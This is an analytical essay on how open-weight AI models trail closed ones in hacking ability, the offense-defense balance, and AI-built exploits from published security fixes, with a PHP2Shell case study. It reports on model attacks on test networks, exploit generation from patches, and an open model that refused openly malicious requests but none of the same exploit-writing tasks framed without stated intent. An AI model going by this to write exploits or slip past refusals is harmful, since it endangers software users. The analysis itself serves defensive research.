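Open-weight models stayed about the same number of months behind closed models, but they became much more capable. In July, the best open-weight model AISI had tested got stuck a third of the way through a weakly defended network. By November, anyone could download a model that sometimes took over a network with standard protections. Closed models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke into the hardest range in every completed run.

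The matches so far, with the lag for each, are:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
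| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4.5 months |

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. It measures this with an index that combines many benchmarks, on which those models trailed by 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for single models are much less certain than the average. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6 points, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. The bottom of that interval is below the score of GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, and the top is level with the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later.

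### Reasons to think the lag is longer

*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not openly available. It also suggests, more speculatively, that the lag in real work is longer still, because large closed developers have more paying customers to learn from. The lag is probably shorter on public benchmarks because developers of open-weight models do more to raise their scores on known tests. Public questions circulate online, so developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident.

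CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points (75% to 81%) on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair. It trailed by 36 points (42% to 78%) on a test that CAISI wrote and kept private, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language.

Some of the gap on private benchmarks may be an artifact. Private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may raise its models' scores. None of the 17 benchmarks tests hacking. AISI's new ranges are probably harder to train for than a public benchmark, and the lag on them was still under five months. So eight to ten months seems too long for hacking, although the private results are a good reason to distrust estimates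 based on public scores.

Distillation could also leave open-weight models weaker at hacking than their general scores suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests. A company that copied Claude's public answers would therefore get few examples of such work. This explanation fits Kimi K3, but not GLM-5.2, which CAISI found closer to the frontier on hacking than on general ability. Moonshot also made up much of the difference within about three months with K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing spent on the later stages of training.

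Closed developers also have models that they haven't released yet, so their lead over downloadable models is longer than the gap between release dates. This makes no difference to outside attackers, who can't use unreleased models, but defenders could start preparing earlier if developers told them what was coming.

### Reasons to think it is shorter

AISI says its July setup probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Someone who downloads a model can write a better agent program, train the model further on hacking tasks, or run it longer than a test allows. Token limits also disadvantage models that need a lot of text to reach an answer, though this effect may be modest. When AISI raised the limit on its narrow tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

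The tests also compare models' results per run, but an attacker cares about results per dollar. At AISI's prices, one run of Opus on The Last Ones cost as much as 71 runs of V4-Pro. Extra runs help a model that succeeds occasionally, as Kimi K3 did, but not one that gets stuck at the same step every time.

A bigger reason is that both institutes tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare ability, but members of the public get closed models with the safeguards on. In the December test, Kimi ran exactly as Moonshot offers it. For an attacker whom no US company has vetted, the best open-weight model may therefore be more useful than anything on sale, and the practical lag may be close to zero or negative.

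Open-weight models' safeguards are weak. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated bad purpose, it refused none. Fewer refusals can also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the leading US models declined to help.

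### What developers have tried

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but waited until August 28 to publish the weights so that it could test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios reports that the company had let the model practice finding vulnerabilities during training, and that selected security partners got access first. Z.ai says in the model's documentation that its hacking skills developed faster than expected (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for the previous version. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, it scored 84.5, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June. It was still well behind the best closed models at writing exploits.

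Two weeks is short compared with a lag of four months or more, and only slightly longer than Moonshot's normal schedule, which left up to 11 days between launch and the release of weights for both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. Z.ai's partners could use the time to find and report flaws, but users could remove any safeguards the company added in that time once the weights were out.

Moonshot tried to limit what the model learned about hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability had been rising as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage of training, where the model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

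The company then compared the released model with a version trained on everything. Each had three attempts per task to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released one failed twice as often but still solved 81.0%. K3.1 Pro was still better at this than Kimi K3. Much of the skill in writing exploits is skill in programming, and a company that sells a coding model can't remove that.

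AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer kept to that rule, the lag behind closed models could not fall much below three months. But the rule sets no upper limit on ability, because Moonshot may release stronger models as closed developers do.

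### What could change the lag

The lag would change most if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their weights. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from only a few companies. Meta used to publish the weights of its main models, but Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark of April 2026 as available only through Meta's own service. It lists several of Alibaba's larger Qwen models as similarly restricted. If Moonshot and Z.ai also withheld their weights, the lag would depend on the next-best developer still publishing, and it could suddenly grow by months.

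Governments could force such a decision. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. AsiaOne reports that the draft was still open for comment. Its effect on open-weight models would depend on whether officials treat publishing a general coding model as exporting such a tool. Axios reports that the Trump administration also appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

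Controls on the sale of advanced chips to China work more slowly. Moonshot got from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro largely by using more computing power for training, so a company with fewer chips would probably have taken longer. But the controls have less effect if developers find training methods that need less computing power.

Theft would shorten the lag most abruptly, since stolen weights could put a frontier model online within days of its release, or even before it. More deliberate training on hacking tasks, like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, would shorten it gradually. The measured lag would also shrink gradually if closed developers spent longer testing each model before release and the Chinese companies did not, even if nobody's models improved any faster.

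### Preparation time

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. During the lag, defenders with access to the closed model can use that model to find and fix flaws. For the attacks that Mythos 5 could carry out, the lag lasted about four and a half months and ended when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro.

The next such period has already begun. GPT-6 Astra could break into Zero Energy, but K3.1 Pro could not, so by this test a network secured to that standard is safe for now from the best open-weight model, even if nobody is monitoring it. If the usual lag holds, a downloadable model will be able to break in during the first half of 2027. Martin cites a similar forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models sometime in 2027. Organizations that have not yet installed antivirus software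 or switched off weak logins still need to prepare for the models of 2025, and they have a few months to do that and prepare for models like GPT-6 Astra.

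## Why the same tool can help attackers and defenders unequally

Once a strong model is downloadable, defenders can use it as freely as attackers can. Even if both sides gain equally from it, the offense-defense balance can shift toward either one. The result depends largely on how many of their own flaws defenders were already finding, and on how many people want to attack.

### When both sides search harder

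Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance changes when attackers and defenders both invest more. Their simplest example is a wall along a border. Half a wall leaves half the border open, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but not its border with Belgium, apparently partly because of the cost. In 1940, Germany went around the fortifications. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

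The same reasoning applies to the search for zero-days. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, the defender finds each one with probability d, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so on average:

*usable flaws = N × a × (1 − d)*

The table gives the results for a program with 100 flaws when both sides are equally good at finding them.

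| Share each side finds | Attacker finds | Defender also found and fixed | Still usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 98 | 1 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. When both find nearly all of them, the defender has missed very little. If there were 100 flaws, a tool that raised both sides' share from 10% to 50% would therefore increase the number the attacker could use from 9 to 25, and a better tool that raised both to 90% would bring it back down to 9. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. It can happen even when the sides aren't equally skilled. If the attacker found flaws at twice the defender's rate, the number of usable flaws would peak at 50 instead of 25, but it would still fall to zero as the defender's share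 approached 100%.

The formula also implies that an attacker has to find 1 ÷ (1 − d) flaws on average to get one usable flaw. That is 1.1 flaws when the defender has fixed 10% of them, 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Fixing the first 10% therefore adds little to the attacker's work, while going from 90% to 99% increases the number of flaws needed tenfold. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that searching for flaws does defenders little good, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. By this formula, his argument holds for defenders who find a small share of their flaws, but not for those who find most of them.

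It is hard to know which case applies to a real program, because nobody knows how many flaws it has. The overlap between two independent searches gives a rough estimate. If each search finds 50 flaws and 25 are the same, the program probably has about 100 flaws and each search has found half of them. If only 5 are the same, the program probably has about 500 and each search has found a tenth.

Some kinds of conflict never reach the point where more spending favors defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main example is a ship that defends itself against missiles with interceptors. If the ship fires one interceptor at every missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, then on average 2 of 10 missiles get through, and 20 of 100. The attacker keeps gaining as both sides spend more, because the ship cannot close every path through the sky. Software is more like the border, where defenders can close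 every path, since a fix closes a flaw for good on every machine that installs it. However, many machines go without the fix for a long time, and attackers can still use flaws on those machines that the formula treats as closed.

The formula also holds the number of flaws constant, but Lohn expects AI to speed up programming and leave defenders with more code to protect. If the program above grew to 200 flaws and both sides found 90% of them, attackers could use 18, twice as many as when both sides found 10% of 100. Defenders benefit in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than developers add new ones.

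### When both sides run the same model

So far the two searches have been independent, so a flaw the defender missed is no harder for the attacker to find than any other. This was a reasonable assumption for people searching by hand, and Garfinkel and Dafoe cite research suggesting that two parties seldom found the same flaw. It is less reasonable for two copies of one AI model, which have the same training and probably tend to notice the same things. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, and they showed that such overlap favors the defender.

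Their calculation has only one round, so it leaves out which side searches first. The next table includes the search order, again for a program with 100 flaws of which each side finds half.

| | Defender searches and fixes first | Attacker searches first |
|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 25 usable | 50 usable, falling to 25 after the defender's fixes |
| Identical finds | 0 usable | 50 usable, falling to 0 after the defender's fixes |

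If the two searches are independent, going first saves the defender from 25 usable flaws, but if both sides find the same flaws, it saves the defender from all 50. The more their findings overlap, the more it matters who runs the model first.

The real overlap is probably somewhere in between. If two copies of a model gave the same result on 80% of flaws and independent results on the rest, 5 flaws would remain usable after a defender had gone first. Attackers can also reduce the overlap by using a different model, retraining the one they have, or running it many more times than the defender did, since a model's output varies from run to run.

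A defender's lead in ability could make a very large difference or rather little, depending on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap. Lohn gives an example where a strong defending agent has dealt with a million flaws and methods of attack, while a weaker attacking agent has found a thousand. If both drew at random from a pool of two million, about 500 of the attacker's finds would still work, and the defender would need to cover about 99.9% of the pool before the attacker could expect fewer than one working find. But if the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one does, none of the thousand work, and the attacker needs an agent at least as good as the defender's.

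How much the release lag helps defenders therefore also depends on how far the flaws that different models find overlap. If a closed model and the open-weight model that later matches it find much the same flaws, attackers who download the open-weight model will mostly find flaws that a software maker with early access to the closed one has already fixed. If the two models find mostly different flaws, attackers will mostly find ones the maker hasn't fixed. Data on this overlap would do a lot to settle the question, and in 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested collecting it for automated tools.

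### The case that attackers gain more

The usual argument that AI will help attackers more than defenders has four premises:

1. Attackers need only one opening, while defenders have to close all of them.
2. Attackers can afford to fail, and defenders often can't.
3. Attackers can choose the weakest target.
4. Skilled attackers have been scarce, and AI makes their skills cheap.

Corsi and colleagues add that exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. They expect the attacker's advantage to grow as society has more to protect.

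An attacker may need only one way into a network, but getting in is rarely enough. Lohn points out that an intruder may also have to avoid the firewall, install software without setting off the antivirus program, and copy data without triggering an alarm. If there are five such defenses and an attacker gets past each one half the time, about 3% of attempts succeed. That would rise to 33% if AI raised the attacker's chance at each step to 80%, and fall to 0.03% if the defender's AI lowered it to 20%. Layers of defense therefore magnify small changes in skill in either direction. They don't help against flaws like Heartbleed, a bug found in 2014 that let anyone on the internet read private data from the memory of many web servers.

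Failure usually does more harm to defenders than to attackers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded airlines. Companies have good reason to test a fix before they install it, and to hesitate before letting an AI agent disconnect machines or delete files. An attacker whose agent crashes one target can often try another. But Lohn notes that failed attacks can expose the attacker's tools and servers, and that defenders share such discoveries, often automatically. An attacker who uses AI to make more attempts also gives defenders more chances to notice. Exposure matters more to a spy agency that has spent years building its tools than to a criminal who can generate new ones with the same model.

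Attackers can choose their targets, which gives them a large advantage as long as some targets are much weaker than others. Lohn argues that widely available expert-level AI could reduce these differences, because any organization could then set up its systems as well as the largest companies do. Small organizations might even become harder to break into than large ones, since they have fewer systems for an attacker to try. But organizations would have to use the AI, and many of the companies Murphy and Stone describe don't even install free updates. If only the more careful half of companies improve, attackers can move to the rest.

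Murphy and Stone noted that a shortage of experts has spared many poorly defended companies. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* (2026) calls this shortage "attacker scarcity." Irregular adds that AI can end it by speeding up the steps that used to require a specialist, such as finding a new flaw and writing the exploit, even if AI doesn't carry out the whole attack.

Skilled defenders have been scarce too. Lohn cites a shortage of security staff across all industries and notes that one standard US guide to securing information systems runs to almost 500 pages. Much of that work is long and dull rather than difficult, which suits AI well. Small organizations, which had no experts at all, may therefore gain more from AI expertise than attackers will. But the scarcity of skilled attackers protected these organizations without any effort on their part. That protection will end as soon as attackers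 have good enough models, and AI defenses will not replace it until someone decides to set them up.

### What defenders have that attackers lack

Software makers can search a program for flaws before anyone else has it, and customers never have to patch the flaws removed at that stage. For most commercial software, the makers also have the source code, while attackers have to work from the finished program. With open-source software, both sides have the code, but the developers can still test each change before they release it.

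Defenders can also rewrite a program so that certain attacks become impossible. For some programs, they can prove that the code does only what it should. Lohn notes that even a superhuman AI could not break such software directly and would have to attack the assumptions behind the proof, such as the reliability of the hardware. Attackers have no comparable guarantee, because any exploit may stop working.

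Greater computing power helps defenders most during an intrusion. A company can run a large model on its own machines and use it to read every log. An intruder inside the network has to either run a model small enough to go unnoticed on the victim's computers or send data out to a larger one and risk detection. Lohn gives the example of searching a gigabyte of the victim's software for flaws, which is easy for the defender but risky for the intruder. This advantage disappears when the attacker can work elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-source program and search it for flaws for months on a rented server without the developers knowing.

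There are also many more defenders than attackers, and they can pool what they find. Suppose each searcher has a 10% chance of finding a given flaw, independently of the others. One defender would probably miss it, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 defenders would find it, and for shared software one report is enough. Adding attackers raises the chance that one of them finds the flaw in the same way. The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws and equal numbers of searchers on both sides.

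| Searchers on each side | Flaws at least one attacker finds | Of those, flaws that no defender finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 7 | 52 | 25 |
| 20 | 88 | 11 |
| 50 | 99 | 0.5 |

The same rise and fall occurs when the number of people grows instead of the quality of their tools. Wide access to a model could therefore make popular software safer, if enough of the software's users look for flaws and report them. A program that one company wrote for itself has no outside users to do this, so only the company's employees defend it, even though its attackers may have better tools than before.

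Lohn concludes that no single answer covers all of cyber conflict and describes the individual assessments as preliminary. The defensive advantages of testing before release, access to source code and large budgets mostly belong to companies that make software, while organizations that only use it lose more when attack skills become easy to acquire. The claim that wide access to capable models helps attackers more than defenders is therefore more convincing for a small hospital than for the maker of its operating system.

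### Many attackers and a single success

If AI makes attack skills cheap, more people will be able to attack, even if each of them has only a small chance of success. When m people each succeed with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

*1 − (1 − p)^m*

For attackers who each have a 1% chance, this gives:

| Number of attackers | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
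|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10 |

The last column matters most when harms are small and separate. If each success cost one victim $10,000, then 1,000 attackers would cause about $100,000 of losses. Halving each attacker's chance of success would halve the losses, and any other improvement in defense would also reduce them. An insurer would learn very little from knowing that at least one of the 1,000 attackers is almost certain to succeed.

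When a single success would be a catastrophe, the middle column matters most. Halving each attacker's chance of success to 0.5% would lower the chance of a catastrophe only from 99.996% to 99.3%. To lower it to 1%, defenders would have to cut each attacker's chance a thousandfold, to about one in 100,000. Reducing the number of attackers from 1,000 to 1 would have the same effect, which is why people who worry about catastrophes tend to favor limits on access.

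The formula overstates the danger if attackers succeed or fail together. Suppose all 1,000 rely on the same exploit against the same system, and it has a 1% chance of working. Then the chance that any of them succeeds is also 1%, although if one succeeds, they all do. People who download the same model may well get stuck at the same step, so the true chance would probably be lower than the formula gives, though it could still be far too high.

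### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this argument to its extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world, or kept the method secret for long, because other scientists would have discovered it. Only a tiny share of people would want to destroy a city, but if it were one in a million, there would be about 8,000 of them in a world of 8 billion.

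Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless societies become far better at policing individuals and cooperating globally. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

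The more damage an attack does, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count as a vulnerability of civilization. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, it would count, because only one group would have to succeed. The world would stay vulnerable until someone found an affordable way to stop the attack or limit its damage.

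Bostrom treats the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks a general ability to deal with inventions like easy nukes would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody had produced a data series showing a rise in the harm that individuals or small groups can do. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. That is hard to accept, given what one person can do with an automatic rifle or explosives. Hanson also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage that small groups can cause and not found one. Sandberg made the more careful point that the most destructive weapons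 have needed large support teams. AI might weaken that limit if it can do some of the team's work, but it cannot supply materials such as plutonium.

Hanson also argued that extreme and unlikely cases are a poor basis for policy because they can support either side. A powerful world government might itself go disastrously wrong, and Bostrom says little about such dangers in his paper. This is a good objection to building global surveillance now, but a weaker one to the hypothesis itself, which could be true even if every remedy were worse than the danger.

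A lack of past examples is also limited evidence about future inventions. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen argues that an easy way to destroy the world could exist even if no one and nothing has stumbled on it yet, because chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while people who understand the science can search for the dangerous ones directly.

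Nielsen also describes an opposite view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to exist. Which view is right depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can already fight it. A society may therefore be able to make itself less vulnerable without watching everyone.

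Bostrom's argument fits biological weapons much better than computer attacks, none of which has come near his threshold. Most break-ins harm one organization, which can often recover from backups, so for most software the average number of successful attacks matters more than the chance that at least one succeeds. The exceptions are attacks on things that many people depend on at once, such as a power grid or code used in thousands of other programs.

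### Whether the balance changes at all

One can also argue from history that AI will change the balance very little. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, and a teenager's phone now has more computing power than large companies had then. Yet hackers have not taken over the internet, and security has not made them give up. Sequencing a human genome has become more than a hundred thousand times cheaper without any visible rise in biological attacks. Over the past six centuries, war deaths per capita have varied widely but shown almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to aircraft. Anyone who predicts that AI will be different should explain why these earlier advances had so little effect.

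One possible explanation is that most attackers are also defenders. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and a hacking group has to keep the police and its rivals out of its own computers. A tool that favors attack therefore also threatens its users. This explanation fits states and large criminal groups better than a lone attacker who has little to protect.

The larger weakness of the historical argument is that deaths and break-ins don't measure the balance between offense and defense. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns strongly favored defense, yet millions of soldiers died attacking them. The number of deaths depends heavily on how much loss a country will accept before it stops fighting. A record of survival also proves little about the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to record an extinction.

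People also adjust what they build to what they can protect. Public-key encryption, developed in the 1970s, greatly helped defenders by letting two strangers exchange secrets over an open network. People then moved their banking and shopping onto the internet, which gave thieves much more to steal, and online theft continued. Without encryption, the internet might have had a similar rate of theft but far less commerce, and someone comparing only the theft rates would miss the benefit of encryption.

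A shift toward attackers could be just as hard to see. If AI made break-ins much easier, a small clinic might go back to keeping its records offline, and a shop might close its website because it could no longer afford insurance. Neither would appear in the statistics as a victim. The change may be easier to find in security budgets, insurance prices and the services that people stop offering.

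## The time between finding a software flaw and fixing it everywhere

The overlap formula counts a flaw as closed as soon as a defender finds it, but weeks or months can pass before most machines have the fix, and some never get it. AI makes this delay more dangerous for defenders. It finds flaws faster than people can fix them, and attackers can use it to work out from a published fix how to attack machines that don't have it yet.

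### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that runs web servers. The researcher reports it privately to the program's maintainers and usually agrees to an embargo, a promise to say nothing until a fix is ready. The maintainers confirm the flaw, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Then they publish the fix, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. The patch gap is the time between the fix's publication and its installation on a given machine.

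A delay at any of these stages leaves the flaw open. Let f be the share of the flaws defenders find that they also fix in time, before an attacker can use them. The number of usable flaws becomes:

*usable flaws = N × a × (1 − d × f)*

As before, N is the number of flaws in the program, and a and d are the shares that the attacker and defender find. For a program with 100 flaws and two equally good searchers, the results are:

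| Share each side finds | All fixed in time (f = 1) | 90% fixed in time | 50% fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.8 | 50 |

When both sides find only 10% of the flaws, the speed of fixing hardly matters, because attackers mostly use flaws that the defender never found. When both find 90%, fixing only half of the defender's discoveries in time raises the number of usable flaws from 9 to 49.5 per 100.

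The figures in the last column also never fall. Better search gives defenders a long-run advantage only if they fix in time more than half of the flaws they find. Even if both sides found every flaw, defenders would have to fix about 91% of them in time to leave attackers no better off than when both sides found 10%.

### What a fix gives away

A fix changes the faulty code, so anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can see where the fault was. Attackers have done this for decades, but it used to take specialists a long time. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, reports that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used. The study also cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 published flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. Organizations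 that installed fixes within a few weeks were therefore fairly safe.

Open-source developers often put a fix into the public code before they release the update that contains it, so for a while attackers can study the fix but users can't install it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes these fixes as ordinary improvements to draw less attention to them. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time between publishing the code and releasing the update was 19 days.

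### Exploits built from published fixes

Xiao and colleagues gave several of Anthropic's models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages. Each model had the code change and working copies of the software from before and after the fix, but no internet access. To pass, it had to write an exploit that worked on the old version and failed on the new one. Mythos Preview succeeded with eight of the 18, finishing the first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in a total of about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's strongest public model in the test, succeeded with two.

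The researchers then tested the models on 21 fixes for the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program, which is much harder to read. Mythos Preview could crash the unpatched system using 18 of the flaws. For 8 of them, it was the only model to build a complete exploit, one that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. According to Anthropic, Mythos took 31 minutes to reach its first crash. Axios reported this as the time it needed to exploit a Windows flaw, but a crash is an earlier and easier step.

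Microsoft's update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's machines, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those machines received the update.

The results fall short of eight successful attacks on either system. The Firefox exploits ran against one component outside the browser, so a real attacker would still have had to get past the browser's other protections. The Windows flaws were useful only to someone who already had some access to the machine. Xiao and colleagues also write that one person could turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. That goes further than their results, since the model failed on more than half of the fixes in each test.

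Epoch AI tested a complete attack using GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model used fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to compromise six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing. The resulting web page could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened it. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the six were all the versions current between September 17 and October 26, and that the cost was about $1,000 for each. After first being told to look for unshipped fixes, the model worked without help.

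The attacks took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to a November 2026 summary on the Russian site Linux.org.ru. Mozilla's six releases in 40 days average about one a week, so even its current pace can leave an attacker several days. GLM-5.3 had an easier task than Mythos in one respect, because it could choose which fixes to work from instead of having to exploit each one.

Published fixes were also not enough on their own. In all six successful attacks, GLM-5.3 broke out of the browser's isolated process using the same flaw, which nobody had yet made public. The six successes are therefore not independent evidence, but the repetition suggests that searches overlap. If Mozilla had run GLM-5.3 on its own code first, it would probably have found the flaw and blocked all six attacks. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159, released on October 27, after Epoch AI reported it.

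The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 of computing, a hundred times the cost of one Firefox attack. A stronger model might succeed, but the failure suggests that software makers can still make attacks much more expensive.

The formula above assumes that publishing a fix doesn't help attackers, and these experiments show that it does. If b is the chance that an attacker can exploit a flaw once its fix is public, then:

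*usable flaws = N × [a × (1 − d) + b × d × (1 − f)]*

A software maker's search for flaws can make a machine more or less safe, depending on how many of the fixes its owner installs in time. Suppose the maker has a far better model than the attackers and finds 90 of 100 flaws, while attackers find 10% on their own. Let b be 0.4, close to Mythos Preview's success rate in both of Anthropic's tests, and let f describe a single machine. Without the maker's search, attackers could use 10 flaws against that machine. After the maker searches and publishes its fixes, they can use 1 flaw if the owner installs everything in time, 19 if the owner installs half, and 37 if the owner installs nothing.

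### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, caused an emergency that tested all of these stages in public. The flaws, which people came to call PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. They had been in PHP for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

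The longest delay came before a fix existed. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a developer saw the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024, while repairing something else. Nobody knew of a way to exploit it. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking other people's extensions to PHP, and the security team made decisions by consensus. Work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this a "structural failure" and also blames a lack of resources.

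AI changed what people knew about the flaw. The security company Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, as part of an OpenAI program to help open-source projects, and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on August 24. This is one of the few public cases with evidence on whether different AI-assisted searches find the same flaws. Here they did, but the evidence is weak because Calif and OpenAI may well have used similar models. The Foundation had also arranged a scan with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year, but doesn't credit that scan with finding the fault.

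From August 11, the fix was the top priority for all of the Foundation's security staff, and it still took 71 days. The embargo failed just before the release. According to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026), an anonymous post appeared on October 20, and screenshots of it had already spread by the time it came down. A picture of Calif's exploit tool also leaked, and then the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP project released the fix a day early, on October 21. Daubois says the rumors were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details people needed to know what to do.

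Someone may have known about the flaw days before the fixes came out. In *PHP2Shell*, Tsai (2026) collected statements from companies as events unfolded, and one from Amazon describes an attempt on October 17 to use the flaw against one of its honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw. The information might have leaked from one of the organizations under embargo, or the attacker might have found the flaw independently, perhaps with AI. Telling fewer people in advance would reduce the risk of a leak, but secrecy would have achieved little against independent discovery, for which the only remedy was a faster fix. More attempts reached Amazon's honeypots from about 02:00 UTC on October 21, 12 hours before the fixes came out.

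Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Server operators still had to install the published fixes, and they spent the day trying to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right update and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

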